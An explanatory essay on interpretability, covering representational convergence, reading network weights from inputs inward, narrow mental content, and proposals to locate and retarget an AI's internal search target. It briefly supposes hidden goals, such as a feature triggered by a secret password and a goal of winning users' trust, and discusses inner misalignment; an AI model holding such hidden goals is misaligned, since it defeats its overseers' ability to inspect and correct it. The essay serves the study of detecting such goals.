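Structure can make a small amount of outside evidence, such as a few known pairs, much more informative, even where it could not replace that evidence. In a study by Aho and colleagues that Ramidi and Scharp also describe, a simulated learner had to match two new words to two new pictures, using only their similarities to concepts it already knew. It was right about 80 per cent of the time when it knew 21 concepts and about 90 per cent when it knew 83.

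### Are all large models converging?

If all capable networks ended up with the same internal structure, interpreting one would be enough to interpret the rest. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained on different data, even different kinds, such as text and pictures, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They suggest this happens because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions.

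They prove a version of the hypothesis for an idealised world in which every event produces exactly one picture and one piece of text, and no two events produce the same one. Certain networks in this world learn to make the similarity of two items match the logarithm of

P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)),

apart from a constant. The ratio compares how often a and b occur close together with how often they would by chance. If forks and knives each turn up 1 per cent of the time, and both turn up together 0.5 per cent of the time, the ratio is 0.005/0.0001, or 50. It is 50 whether one counts pictures or words, so a vision network and a language network arrive at the same table of similarities.

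The proof assumes nothing about what the events are. Huh and colleagues remark that an event could be any variable that indexes the observations, with no further physical meaning. A world of different events that occurred together in the same pattern would therefore produce the same table. The proof fails when pictures and text carry different information. Huh and colleagues give the example of the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to show in a picture.

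To test the hypothesis on real models, the team used captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture and its caption, they found the pictures that a vision model placed closest to the picture and the captions that a language model placed closest to the caption, then counted how many of these neighbours belonged to the same pairs. The overlap grew as the language models improved, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, or an average of 1.6 matches among ten neighbours. The paper leaves open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with major differences left to explain.

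The researchers supplied the correct matching of captions to pictures, so the score measures how well the two structures agree under that matching. It doesn't show that anyone could have found the matching from the structures alone.

### The evidence from 2026

Four papers published in 2026 re-examine the finding. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out that some similarity scores rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. Wider networks score higher by chance, and deeper ones give researchers more pairs of layers to search for the best match. To measure the effect, they shuffled the captions among the pictures and recalculated the scores.

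They then measured how strongly each score correlated with the language models' ability across 204 pairs of models. For CKA, a score that compares all the similarities at once, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after they allowed for chance. For the overlap between neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are converging on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

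The shuffling also bears on uniqueness, because each shuffle is an alternative matching, and the correct matching does better than the shuffled ones. But a random shuffle leaves only one caption, on average, with its own picture, so these alternatives are almost entirely wrong. The hardest alternatives to rule out would be those that swap a few similar items, such as two pictures of cheese. Random shuffles will practically never include these, because the number of ways to match 1,024 captions to 1,024 pictures has more than 2,600 digits.

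Koepke and colleagues tested agreement about similar items more directly, by enlarging the collection of pictures and captions in which the models' nearest neighbours were found. With 1,024 pairs, the models shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours. With 15 million pairs, they shared 0.8%, which is less than one neighbour for every ten pictures. In a small collection, the closest picture to a car may be the only other car, so both models pick it. In a large one, the vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car, and both are reasonable matches.

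Agreement between two vision models, or between two language models, stayed much higher in the larger collections, with scores between 0.35 and 0.62. Agreement between vision and language models also held up when the team set the number of neighbours to 1 per cent of the collection. Pictures and text thus seem to share broad categories more than fine distinctions. Longer captions increased the agreement between them, but only up to a length of between 100 and 250 words.

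*Back into Plato's Cave* and the work by Gröger and colleagues have also drawn objections. You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that Gröger's team changed two things at once, because their local score counts shared neighbours while their global score compares numerical similarities. You, Jang and colleagues built a global score that ignores exact distances. It links all the items in each model with the shortest possible set of connections and counts how many connections the two models share. This score also rose with ability after the correction for chance, but it weakened when they required the lengths of the connections to agree.

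Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that such a set of connections always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the models they studied, these links made up about 88 per cent of the shared connections, so the new score mostly repeats the old one. They also attribute part of the drop in Koepke's larger collections to ten neighbours covering a shorter distance when there are more items. They found that the correction for chance can itself reverse a trend. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, it turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85 because it was applied to the best-matching pair of layers. They consider it an open question whether whole structures are converging.

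The map reply depends more on how detailed the agreement is than on whether it grows with size. The coin-toss example suggests that the last ambiguities to disappear are swaps between items with similar relations, and vision and language models agree least on fine detail. Matching a language model to a vision model might therefore show that a variable has to do with food without showing that it stands for cheese. Matching two language models is more likely to settle such details. When Koepke and colleagues compared how six language models ordered the similarities among descriptions of things in the same category, the correlations between models were 0.94 to 0.98.

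### From a shared concept to a goal

All these methods compare an unlabelled structure with one that somebody has already interpreted, such as the Finnish table with the English one, or the map with an atlas. If the match is good, an investigator can learn what a new network's variables stand for without testing what they respond to, but only because other people have already done that work on something else. The match can also pass on their mistakes. *The Concept of Representation in ML* points out that matching doesn't solve the disjunction problem either. If two networks both have a variable that activates for cheese and for a few yellow sponges, their structures can match perfectly without showing whether responding to the sponges is a mistake.

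*Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* (2024), which is about brains and conscious experience, calls it a fallacy to assume that copying a structure is enough to copy its content. It argues that content also depends on how the rest of the system uses the structure. A defender of the map reply could accept this and include the rest of the system in the structure to be matched, but then the whole system's outputs would also need an interpretation.

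Goals raise a further difficulty, because a system can represent something without pursuing it, as the CoinRun agent may have done with coins. A language model that can discuss theft must represent theft in some way. An investigator who translated one of its variables as "theft" would have learned something that is probably true of every capable language model, including those that refuse to help people steal.

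Convergence would make this worse, because the more alike two agents' representations are, the less an investigator can learn from them about how the agents differ. Suppose two agents represent their surroundings identically, but one seeks cheese and the other avoids it. To tell them apart, the investigator would have to look at how each agent uses the cheese variable and know what its outputs do.

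She might also be looking for a goal that the interpreted network has no concept of. The maze network was trained in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right, and it may be aimed at some mixture of cheese and corner that no language has a word for. A method like vec2vec converts every vector into some point in the known space, so it could translate this mixture as "cheese", and a reader would not know what the translation had left out.

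## Can the weights be read from the inputs inward, without running the network?

A reader needs a labelled word table to interpret an unlabelled one, but can start interpreting a whole network from its inputs. The first layer connects directly to them, and engineers usually know what each one represents, such as the brightness of the top-left pixel. With that knowledge, the reader can work out from the weights what a first-layer unit responds to, then treat that unit as a known input to the second layer, and continue inward. For the grid agent that sought red keys, this takes one step. If a stands for a key and b for red, the formula h = max(0, a + b − 1) shows, without running the network, that h is active only for red keys.

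### From pixels to shapes

People can view the first-layer weights of an image-recognition network as small pictures because each unit has just three weights for each position in its input patch, one per colour channel.

At each position, a unit in a later layer has a weight for every channel of the layer before, usually far more than three. *Visualizing Weights* describes a way to compress these weights to three numbers per position and display them as colours. The pictures often show neat spatial patterns, such as horizontal bands in the last layers of some networks. But they don't show what the unit detects, because the colours no longer stand for anything known.

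The paper extends the reading inward with expanded weights, made by multiplying the weights of neighbouring layers together. Suppose unit p adds up the brightness of two upper pixels, unit q adds up the brightness of the two below them, and a second-layer unit has a weight of 1 from p and −1 from q. Multiplying the weights along each path gives that unit an expanded weight of 1 for each upper pixel and −1 for each lower pixel. The unit therefore detects a bright area above a dark one, and we can display its expanded weights as a picture, as we can with first-layer weights.

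The same method works on some real neurons. One neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, gets its strongest inputs from five neurons that distinguish black and white from colour. The expanded weights show that together these connections detect an absence of colour in the centre of the patch. Researchers also use expanded weights to skip layers that compress many channels into a few, because each channel in such a layer tends to carry several unrelated pieces of information.

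### When opposite contributions cancel

Expanded weights treat the network as if it only multiplied and added. Real units also replace negative sums with zero, and sometimes that step matters. Let t be the brightness of an upper pixel and b the brightness of the pixel below it, and consider three units:

u = max(0, t − b)

v = max(0, b − t)

w = u + v

Unit w detects a boundary between the pixels, whichever is brighter. If t is 1 and b is 0, then u is 1, v is 0 and w is 1. If t is 0 and b is 1, w is again 1. If the pixels are equal, w is 0. But t has an expanded weight of 1 through u and −1 through v, which add up to 0. The weights for b also add up to 0, so the expanded weights wrongly suggest that neither pixel affects w.

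Some neurons in InceptionV1 detect boundaries between finely patterned and smooth areas, whichever side the pattern is on. They receive input from neurons that each prefer the pattern on a particular side. A fine pattern therefore excites a boundary detector through some routes and inhibits it through others, so the expanded weights from two layers back are near zero.

A reader could avoid the mistake in the small example by considering the cases where u is active and where v is active separately. But 100 such units have 2^100 possible combinations of on and off, which is more than 10^30, although many of these may be impossible in practice. *Visualizing Weights* suggests calculating the greatest effect that one neuron could have on another, or examining the effect on particular inputs, which requires running the network.

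The paper's usual way of labelling hidden neurons also involves running the network. A program makes the synthetic picture for each neuron by repeatedly adjusting an image to make the neuron respond more strongly. The method needs no photographs, but the picture is still evidence of how the neuron responds to inputs.

### Finding a feature's words in a language model

A language model's input tokens are a more convenient starting point than pixels, because each token is already a word or part of one. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents WeightLens, a method that uses this to describe a model's internal variables. The paper applies it to the features of transcoders, networks that imitate one layer of a model using many more units, only a few of which are active at a time.

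Each feature has an encoder, a list of weights that determines what activates it, and a decoder, a list that determines what it passes on. The direct contribution of one feature to a later one is

(activation of the earlier feature) × (its decoder · the later feature's encoder).

The dot stands for the dot product, as in the study of face cells. Only the first factor depends on the input, so a reader can calculate the second from the weights alone.

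WeightLens first takes the same kind of product between a feature's encoder and the model's list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. It keeps the tokens whose scores stand out, which for the language model GPT-2 means at least four standard deviations from the average. It then looks for earlier features that connect unusually strongly to this one and adds the tokens already found for them. If an early feature responds to "cheese" and feeds strongly into a later one, "cheese" becomes a candidate for the later one too.

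Finally, the method runs the model on the candidates and discards any token that fails to activate the feature. The threshold alone would let some tokens through by chance. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so if a feature's scores followed a bell curve, one or two tokens would score four standard deviations above the average even if the feature were unrelated to any token. WeightLens therefore finds its candidates without running the model but relies on short runs to check them.

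The team compared WeightLens's descriptions with ones from methods that search large text collections for passages that activate a feature. A language model scored both sets for about 250 features per layer. WeightLens did as well or better overall on features that respond to particular tokens. Its descriptions were generally clearer, meaning that a language model could use them to write text that activated the feature. The older methods scored higher on purity, which measures whether a feature stays inactive on text that does not fit its description. The team takes this as a sign that many features also depend on context, which WeightLens does not detect.

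WeightLens produced descriptions that passed the check for 58.8 per cent of features in GPT-2, 32.7 per cent in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4 per cent in Llama-3.2-1B. In Gemma and Llama, the share fell in the middle layers and partly recovered in later ones, where some features link a word to a common continuation, as in "apologize for". Descriptions based on activations were also poor for the features WeightLens could not describe, so starting from weights is not the only cause of the difficulty.

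The method misses the pattern behind one feature in Gemma's layer 12, which responds to things the text has already mentioned or marked with words such as "the", "this" or "former". No list of tokens could describe this feature, because the same word activates it in some sentences and not in others. Golimblevskaia and colleagues found the pattern by tracing which earlier words contributed to the feature's activation in real passages.

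### Strong connections that do no good

The largest weights can mislead a reader even when she knows what every input and output token is. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies a one-layer model with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. All parts of the model pass information through a shared list of 256 numbers, so the tokens cannot all have directions at right angles to one another.

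For example, three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to each other. Suppose three tokens have directions of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart. The dot product of each direction with itself is 1, and with each of the others it is −0.5. If training gives a feature a strong positive connection to one token, the feature gets negative connections to the other two as a result, whether or not they help. Such side effects are called interference weights when they are useless or harmful.

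To look for them, the team multiplied the model's weights together to get the direct effect of each token, position and feature on the others. This turned 2.9 million parameters into roughly 331 million virtual weights. In one example, the model has to finish the word ACETYLCHOLINE with "E" after the token "IN", but the largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to an output is the one to "utions". In the training data, "utions" never follows "IN", so this connection can only make the model's predictions worse.

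The connection does little harm because other routes outweigh it. The model's prediction is the sum of three contributions: one directly from the current token and its position, one from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and one from the layer of units that the transcoder imitates. Their highest-scoring tokens are "Mrs", "ely" and "ATION" respectively, but all three give "E" a fairly high score, so "E" has the highest total. Reading any one route alone would therefore give the wrong continuation.

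Turner and colleagues measured each virtual weight's effectiveness, which is how much it changes the model's output probabilities on average. For a sample of weights, they also measured helpfulness, which is how much worse the model's predictions get when the weight is removed. Large weights were not reliably effective or helpful. The weight to "utions" was about a thousandth as effective as the best weights from "IN". In other cases the largest weights made sense, such as those from a feature for Chinese text to the tokens that begin Chinese characters.

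Another feature, which responds to new lines in computer code, poses the same problem as the boundary detectors. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions almost cancel. A reader who looked only at those weights might therefore wrongly conclude that the feature tracks where a token is. It relies on attention to signal that the surrounding text is code, and negative weights from other blank-space tokens stop it from responding to them.

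Deleting the least effective 70 per cent of the virtual weights increased the model's error by only about 0.01, compared with an error of about 3.33 at the end of training. But that still leaves many weights to interpret. About half of the weights in a random sample were helpful on average, and counting only those whose benefit was statistically clear would still leave tens of millions in a very small model. The team suspects that a better choice of variables would leave fewer.

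Effectiveness was calculated by running the model on about 537 million tokens of text. To know which connections matter, a reader therefore needs to know what inputs the model typically receives, as well as what each input stands for. She also has to be careful about discarding connections that do nothing on ordinary text, because they are still part of the model and might matter on an unusual input.

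### Predicting what a fly sees

Neuroscientists have tried a similar reading of the fruit fly's brain. They now have connectomes, maps of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses. But they have recorded the visual responses of fewer than 20 per cent of the cell types that lie wholly within the optic lobe, the part of the brain behind each eye.

Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, used the fly connectome to predict what Dm3 cells respond to, although nobody had reported recording from them. Their strongest inputs come from Tm1 cells, one for each hexagonal pixel of the fly's compound eye. For each Dm3 cell, Seung marked the pixels whose Tm1 cells connect to it. The marked areas were typically about four times as long as they were wide, and they pointed in a different direction for each of the three types of Dm3 cell.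 He concluded that each type responds to lines or edges at its own angle.

This reads inward from known inputs, like displaying first-layer weights as pictures. Going by the cells' physical shape would have led to a different answer, because their branches extend over many more pixels than their strong connections do.

Seung started from earlier experiments in which physiologists had found that a Tm1 cell responds to darkening in a region of the scene about one pixel wide. He also assumed that a Dm3 cell adds up its inputs, and he used chemical and genetic evidence to judge which cells excite others and which inhibit them.

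Seung's predictions become less certain further from the inputs. Cells called LC15 receive input from cells for all three angles, so he reasoned that a line at any of those angles should activate them, and existing recordings support this. Cells called LC10e receive input for two angles. If either input is enough to activate them, they respond to lines at either angle, but if they need both at once, they might detect corners. Which they do depends on their threshold, which the wiring diagram does not include. In an artificial network, the threshold is one of the stored numbers, so a reader could look it up.

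In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) filled in such missing numbers by assuming what the circuit is for. Their model had 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections taken from the connectome, which left 734 numbers unknown, such as the strength of a synapse between two types of cell. They fed video into the model's light-sensing cells and trained it to detect motion, without recordings of neural activity.

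The researchers trained 50 versions of the network and compared the ten best with the results of 26 earlier studies. Taken together, the ten correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more strongly to increases or decreases in light. Versions with the right wiring but random values for the unknown parameters also did well on this test, but predicted motion responses poorly.

The assumption about the task left some ambiguity. In real flies, T4c cells respond to upward motion. They responded to upward motion in some of the 50 versions, to downward motion in others, and had no preferred direction in the rest. The average error on the motion task was 5.297 for the upward group and 5.316 for the downward group, a difference of less than half a per cent. These two groups gave opposite roles to two other cell types, and a recording of T4c was enough to identify the right group.

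Someone reading an artificial network's weights would not face this ambiguity, because the file contains the 734 numbers. In a separate test on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, Lappalainen and colleagues reconstructed unit activity much more accurately when they had estimates of connection strength as well as a map of the connections. But their method can't be used to discover a network's goal, because it starts from an assumption about the circuit's goal.

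Later experiments have tested how well wiring predicts responses in general. *Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function* (Currier and Clandinin, 2025) reports recordings from 91 types of fly cell. Predictions from the connectome were good for the line angle a cell prefers, the kind of prediction Seung made for Dm3, but poor for the size of the area a cell responds to. *Connectomes*, a review of the field, adds that outside vision, wiring diagrams have more often completed and confirmed existing accounts than produced unexpected ones.

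Predicting neural activity from wiring has gone worse for the worm *C. elegans*. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, Andrew Leifer's team trained a model to predict neuronal responses from the worm's connectome, but the model could not reproduce the signals the team had measured. Neurons often responded to neurons they weren't connected to, probably because of chemical signals that the connectome leaves out. A weights file has no such gap if it comes with the network's architecture, because the two together determine every activation for a given input.

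### What the reader has to bring

So someone with the weights, the architecture and the input code can calculate how any internal variable would respond to any input. Running the network on a chosen input saves her the work but gives her no information she could not have calculated. In principle, then, reading the weights from the inputs inward can replace test runs, but it still requires the input code.

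The code is easy to overlook because it usually comes with the network. A first-layer unit with weights of 1, −1 and 0 for a pixel's three colour channels compares red with green if the channels are in the usual order, but blue with green if blue comes first, as it does in some image software. WeightLens needs the vocabulary list that matches each row of numbers to a token. Without it, the method could show only that a feature responds to, say, row 8,412.

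In the fly's visual system, nerve fibres cross between the eye and the medulla, the region that contains the Dm3 cells, so the medulla's map of the scene is a mirror image of the eye's. Motion from back to front across the eye runs from front to back across the medulla. An anatomist who didn't know about the crossing could correctly identify a cell that detects motion along this line and still get the direction backwards. Swapping the corridor agent's two sensors misleads a reader in the same way, because it changes what the inputs mean without changing the circuit.

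An investigator could learn the code without behavioural tests, by reading the documentation, inspecting the camera and its cable, or asking the engineer.

The code contributes more in some networks than in others. In the corridor agent's code, channel A stands for cheese, so the code supplies the content of the goal almost directly. In a camera's code, each input stands only for the amount of red, green or blue at a certain point. From this, a reader of the maze network could conclude that some channels track a small patch of yellow. To conclude that they track cheese, she would also need to know that the program draws cheese as a yellow patch, which is a fact about the maze, not the wiring of the inputs.

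### How far inward the reading reaches

Reading the weights this way is most likely to find a goal that stays close to the inputs. Suppose training had left a language model with a feature that responds to one rare password and strongly favours the output "open". WeightLens looks for such links between tokens, so it might find this one even if nobody had thought to test the password, which would be an advantage over behavioural tests.

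A goal such as winning the user's trust is much further from the inputs. No particular word stands for it, since people can express trust without using the word "trust". A feature that tracked it would have to combine many words according to their context, and WeightLens does worst on such features. The reader could still calculate the feature's response to any conversation, but she would have to choose the conversations and recognise what the ones that activated it had in common, just as a researcher running the model would.

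Mistakes also accumulate, because each label depends on earlier ones. Tracing one chain of features through all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B takes 25 steps. If each step had an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, the whole chain would be right about 28 per cent of the time. This is only an illustration, since real errors are unlikely to be independent and some features have shorter routes to the input. Checking labels against a few runs of the network along the way, as WeightLens does, would catch many mistakes.

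Reading the weights inward from the inputs also shows only what activates a variable, not what the variable is for, and identifying a goal requires both. One feature in Gemma's layer 21 activates on words such as "on" and mainly makes the model produce phrases like "the basis of" or "based on". A reader who followed the weights only from the input side would label it "on". To find its role, she would also have to trace its connections to the outputs and know which word each output stands for.

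## What can be said about a goal from the inside alone?

Reading a network's weights from the inputs inward requires knowing the input code. Two replies to the argument are compatible with this, because they involve finding less than the full content of a goal. The first is to look for a kind of content that stays the same whatever the inputs stand for. The second is to try to find where a network stores its goal without working out what the goal is.

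### Content that a duplicate would share

Narrow content is content that any exact duplicate of a system would share, whatever its surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* explains it by contrasting a penny's shape, which depends only on the penny, with its being in someone's pocket, which depends on where the penny is. An exact duplicate in a drawer would have the same shape. If the corridor agent has any narrow content, that content stays the same when the engineer swaps the sensors.

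One reason to believe in narrow content is that people pursue things that don't exist. A man may spend years trying to photograph a ghost. If there are no ghosts, they can't help determine the content of his goal, yet the goal explains why he sits up all night in old houses. The philosopher Gabriel Segal argues from such cases that we reason and act the same way whether or not the thing we have in mind is real. He suspects that narrow content explains our actions even when the thing is real.

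A story by Saul Kripke gives another reason. Pierre grows up in France believing "Londres est jolie". He later moves to London, learns English without translating from French, and comes to believe "London is not pretty". He never finds out that Londres and London are the same city. His beliefs contradict each other when described by what they are about, but he has not reasoned badly. An AI system with separate, unconnected variables for London and Londres might have the goal of keeping lorries out of London and still send them all to Londres. An investigator who labelled both variables "London" could not explain the plan.

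Conceptual-role theories offer one account of what narrow content could be. They hold that a state's content is its place among other states: what leads to it, what it leads to, and how it helps turn sensory inputs into behaviour. The philosopher Ned Block set out this approach in 1986. Suppose a person has a mental symbol, *, that joins two thoughts. When she believes P and believes Q, she tends to believe P*Q, and when she believes P*Q, she tends to believe P and to believe Q. It is natural to conclude that * means "and", even without knowing what P and Q are about.

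But we need to know which of her states are beliefs. If the same pattern held among the thoughts she rejects, * would mean "or", because a person who rejects "P or Q" should reject both P and Q. The electrical gate has the same ambiguity, since it computes AND or OR depending on which voltage stands for 1.

Conceptual roles are less helpful with words like "cheese". The corridor agent's channel A, for example, has the same role whether it responds to cheese or to traps, so under the theory we can describe its content only as "something to approach".

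Another difficulty is that if all of a state's connections count towards its content, changing one belief changes the content of nearly all the others. In a neural network, one more training step can alter most of the weights slightly, so every variable would get new content. A defender of this view could count only the important connections, but she would need a principled way to choose them.

### "The clear liquid around here"

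Chalmers suggests three ways for interpretability to accommodate externalism, the view that content depends on a system's surroundings:

1. The interpreter can add facts about the environment to the facts about the network. Chalmers notes that it isn't obvious in advance how to specify these facts, and that some of them may be unknown.
2. She can limit herself to narrow content.
3. She can mix the two, using facts about the environment where she has them and relatively narrow descriptions where she does not.

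For a relatively narrow description, Chalmers replaces "water" with "the clear liquid around here", which he thinks usually loses little explanatory power. This description works well for Oscar1 and Oscar2, the duplicates on Earth and Twin Earth. Each wants the clear liquid around him, so we can predict, without knowing any chemistry, that each will go to the tap when thirsty.

Whether the inside of a system fixes the description "the clear liquid around here" depends on the description's wording. "Around here" is necessary because "the clear liquid" alone would fit the liquid in the lakes on both planets. Both men follow the same rule for "here", which is that it refers to wherever the speaker is. So what is inside each man could fix the rule without fixing the place "here" refers to.

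"Liquid" is harder, because something can look and behave like a liquid without being one. Dry sand, for example, pours and takes the shape of a bucket. The word's meaning may also depend on how experts use it, as with "arthritis" in an example by the philosopher Tyler Burge. A man believes he has arthritis in his thigh, but he is wrong because arthritis affects only the joints. If his community also used the word for other ailments, he could have the same internal states but a different belief, which might be true. If "liquid" works the same way, what Oscar1 wants depends partly on how physicists use the word.

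Even "clear", which seems closer to raw experience, depends on the sensor. Water is clear to an ordinary camera and opaque to a thermal one. If we connected a thermal camera to a network that had learned about clear things from ordinary photographs, the same internal pattern would pick out different things.

We could try to replace the troublesome words. "Liquid" might become "stuff that pours and takes the shape of its container", but then "pours" and "container" need replacing too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that there are enough purely narrow words to replace them all. In a network, though, the replacements end at the input channels. For the corridor agent, this leaves "the cell where channel A is on", which is narrow but would not help a grocer decide whether to buy the agent. Chalmers's third option gives more useful descriptions because it stops at words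 like "clear", but an interpreter can use those words only if she knows something about the sensors.

### Is narrow content really content?

Block asked this question about his own theory. The content of a belief should determine when it is true, and the content of a goal should determine when it is satisfied. The main objection to narrow content is that it determines neither.

The objection is easiest to see on a view that Stephen White and Jerry Fodor developed, in which narrow content is a rule for getting from surroundings to ordinary content. For the corridor agent, the rule gives "cheese" in surroundings where channel A responds to cheese, and "traps" where it responds to traps. If the agent is standing in a cell with a trap, we can't tell from the rule alone whether it has reached its goal, because we also need to know what channel A responds to.

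Defenders answer by treating the surroundings as part of the situation they are judging. Suppose Oscar looks at a beaker and thinks "that is water". We can list situations that differ both in what the beaker contains and in which liquid he learned to call "water".

| Oscar learned "water" from | The beaker holds | His thought is |
|---|---|---|
| XYZ | XYZ | true |
| H2O | H2O | true |
| H2O | sulphuric acid | false |

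We can fill in the last column without knowing which row describes the real world. Oscar and any duplicate of him therefore share the set of situations in which the thought is true. Chalmers similarly takes a thought's narrow content to be the set of situations in which the thinker should accept the thought if she took the situation to be real. In the same way, the corridor agent's goal is satisfied in every situation where the agent is in a cell that holds the kind of thing its channel A responds to.

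This answers the objection, because the set gives conditions for truth or satisfaction. Its usefulness depends on how varied the situations are. To draw up the table, we must decide what counts as having the same thought in different surroundings. Block and Robert Stalnaker argue that all the obvious choices fail. If the thinker only needs to have the same mental symbol, we must include situations where the symbol for "water is wet" means that dogs have fur. If the symbol must keep its ordinary meaning, we lose the row for XYZ. If it must keep its narrow content, we need to know the narrow content before we draw up the table.

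Someone with only a weights file is in a position like the first of these. She can hold the weights constant, but the situations she has to consider then include every possible wiring. In some, the agent's goal is satisfied when it reaches cheese, and in others when it reaches a trap, a lamp or a child. She can correctly state what would satisfy the goal, but she can't tell from that statement whether the agent is safe to switch on.

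### Finding the target without reading it

Suppose an engineer has a satellite navigation unit whose documentation is lost. She finds a stored number that the unit uses to score every route. She can conclude that this number stands for the destination, watch whether it changes during a journey, and copy it into another unit of the same model. But she can't use the unit to send a car to the hospital until she learns which number stands for the hospital.

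John Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposes to control AI systems by changing a stored target of this kind. He assumes that a capable AI will contain a general search process that can work towards many targets, and internal concepts that match the ones people care about. Researchers would find the AI's concept for the target they want, such as the user's intention, then find the search process and rewire it to aim at that concept.

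Wentworth argues that this method would eliminate the inner alignment problem, the risk that training leaves an AI with a goal other than the intended one. People would still have to choose a good target, and he doesn't think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

For the second step, researchers need to be able to recognise search. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) lists four parts that a search algorithm needs, none of which has to refer to cheese: a representation of states, a model of which state each action leads to, a rule for choosing which states to explore next, and a way of choosing between the resulting plans.

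Suppose a new corridor agent stores a number, g. For each possible move, it predicts the number of the cell it would reach, p, and calculates

score = −|p − g|.

The agent then makes the move with the higher score. If g is 4 and the agent is in cell 2, moving right scores −|3 − 4| = −1 and moving left scores −|1 − 4| = −3, so it moves right. If we change g to 1, moving right scores −2 and moving left scores 0, so it moves left.

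An investigator could recognise the parts without labels, because p differs for each option, g is the same for all of them, and the score compares the two. She could check that p is a prediction by recording it and seeing whether it matches the agent's position variable one step later. An agent that had only memorised a response to each situation would have no set of options to compare and no single number that could be changed to redirect it.

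She can also replace g without knowing what is in any of the cells, but to send the agent to the cheese, she has to know which number leads there. Wentworth's first step therefore requires the kind of knowledge that the second reply was supposed to do without. He expects this step to be more like writing the target in the AI's "internal concept-language" than picking a concept from a list. An investigator who can't read that language could copy a phrase from it but not compose a new instruction. A post called *the pointer resolution problem* adds that even if an AI has concepts for what people care about, they could be very fuzzy.

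A network may also have no single target to replace. A commenter on Wentworth's post gives the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with many shortcuts for judging whether a move is likely to win. If someone told it to collect as many pawns as possible, those shortcuts would no longer help, and its table of solved endgames would be useless. Part of its goal of winning is in the shortcuts, so changing the target of the search would not be enough. A defender of the proposal replies that some shortcuts are useful for any target, such as straight-line distance in a maze. How much of a network's goal is in one place is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between networks.

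Search can also have several targets at once. A person who wants to hold a party may first look for a room, then for the key to the room. The defender says researchers should replace only the outermost target, which gives rise to the others. Structure could help identify it, because cancelling the party would end the search for the key, but finding the key would leave the plan for the party in place.

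### What came first in the Sokoban study

Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a search algorithm in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck, and planning ahead matters. The network learned by trial and error, without being given a model of the game.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues had already studied a network of the same design. They first guessed which concepts it might plan with, including the direction in which the player would next push a box off a given square. The correct label for each square depended on what the network did later, so they could assign the labels only after watching the whole game. They then trained probes to read the concepts from the activations, and used what the probes had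 learned to steer the network. In specially designed levels, 90 to 99 per cent of attempts to make the player walk a longer route than it would normally choose succeeded, depending on the layer they edited. Attempts to make it push a box along a longer route succeeded 56 to 81 per cent of the time.

Taufeeque and colleagues found a simpler representation. Their network has 96 channels, each a grid that roughly lines up with the board. They inspected all of them and identified 59 as path channels, which hold the plan. In a channel for pushing boxes right, for example, a high activation at a square means a box there will go right. When the team erased what these 59 channels had carried over from the previous step, the network's success rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5 per cent.

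Once the team had labelled the channels, they could interpret the kernels, the small grids of weights that connect channels at neighbouring squares. Some kernels extend a path by one square in its current direction, working forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares. Weaker kernels let a path turn. Walls produce negative activations that travel back along a path and erase it, so another route can replace it. Where two routes compete at a square, the channels for different directions suppress one another until only the strongest stays active. When the team deleted the connections between the "down" and "right" channels in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

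The researchers recognised the planning machinery only after they had linked its variables to boxes, squares and directions. They followed the same order when they checked four more networks. A program first labelled the channels by how well they predicted future moves, and then the researchers averaged the kernels between channels with particular labels.

Someone might still manage it the other way round. The competition between directions has a simple numerical signature. If s is the average weight from a direction's channels to themselves and c is the average weight to the channels for other directions, then

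(s − c) / (|s| + |c|)

equals 1 when each direction strengthens itself and suppresses the others. The team found that this number rose from about −1 to 1 within the first 1 per cent of training. They calculated it for channels they had already labelled, but a patient reader could search for groups of unlabelled channels that give a value near 1. She might find four such groups, notice that their kernels spread activity in four directions, and conclude that the network builds chains between two kinds of starting point.

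Calling this planning takes another step, because a network that forecasts how two fires will spread towards each other and die out at firebreaks could have many of the same kernels. The chains in the Sokoban network are plans because they determine which way the player moves, and a reader can't know that without knowing that the outputs are moves.

The study also shows how understanding the mechanism can correct a guess about what a network prefers, in this case that it values short routes. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the path channels keep track of length, even though each step slightly reduced the network's reward during training. The network usually takes a short route because it extends every path at the same speed, and the short one connects first. To test this, the team started the network with a route of 13 squares and a route of 7 already drawn, each with two squares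 left. It chose the longer one, which arrived with a stronger activation. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter.

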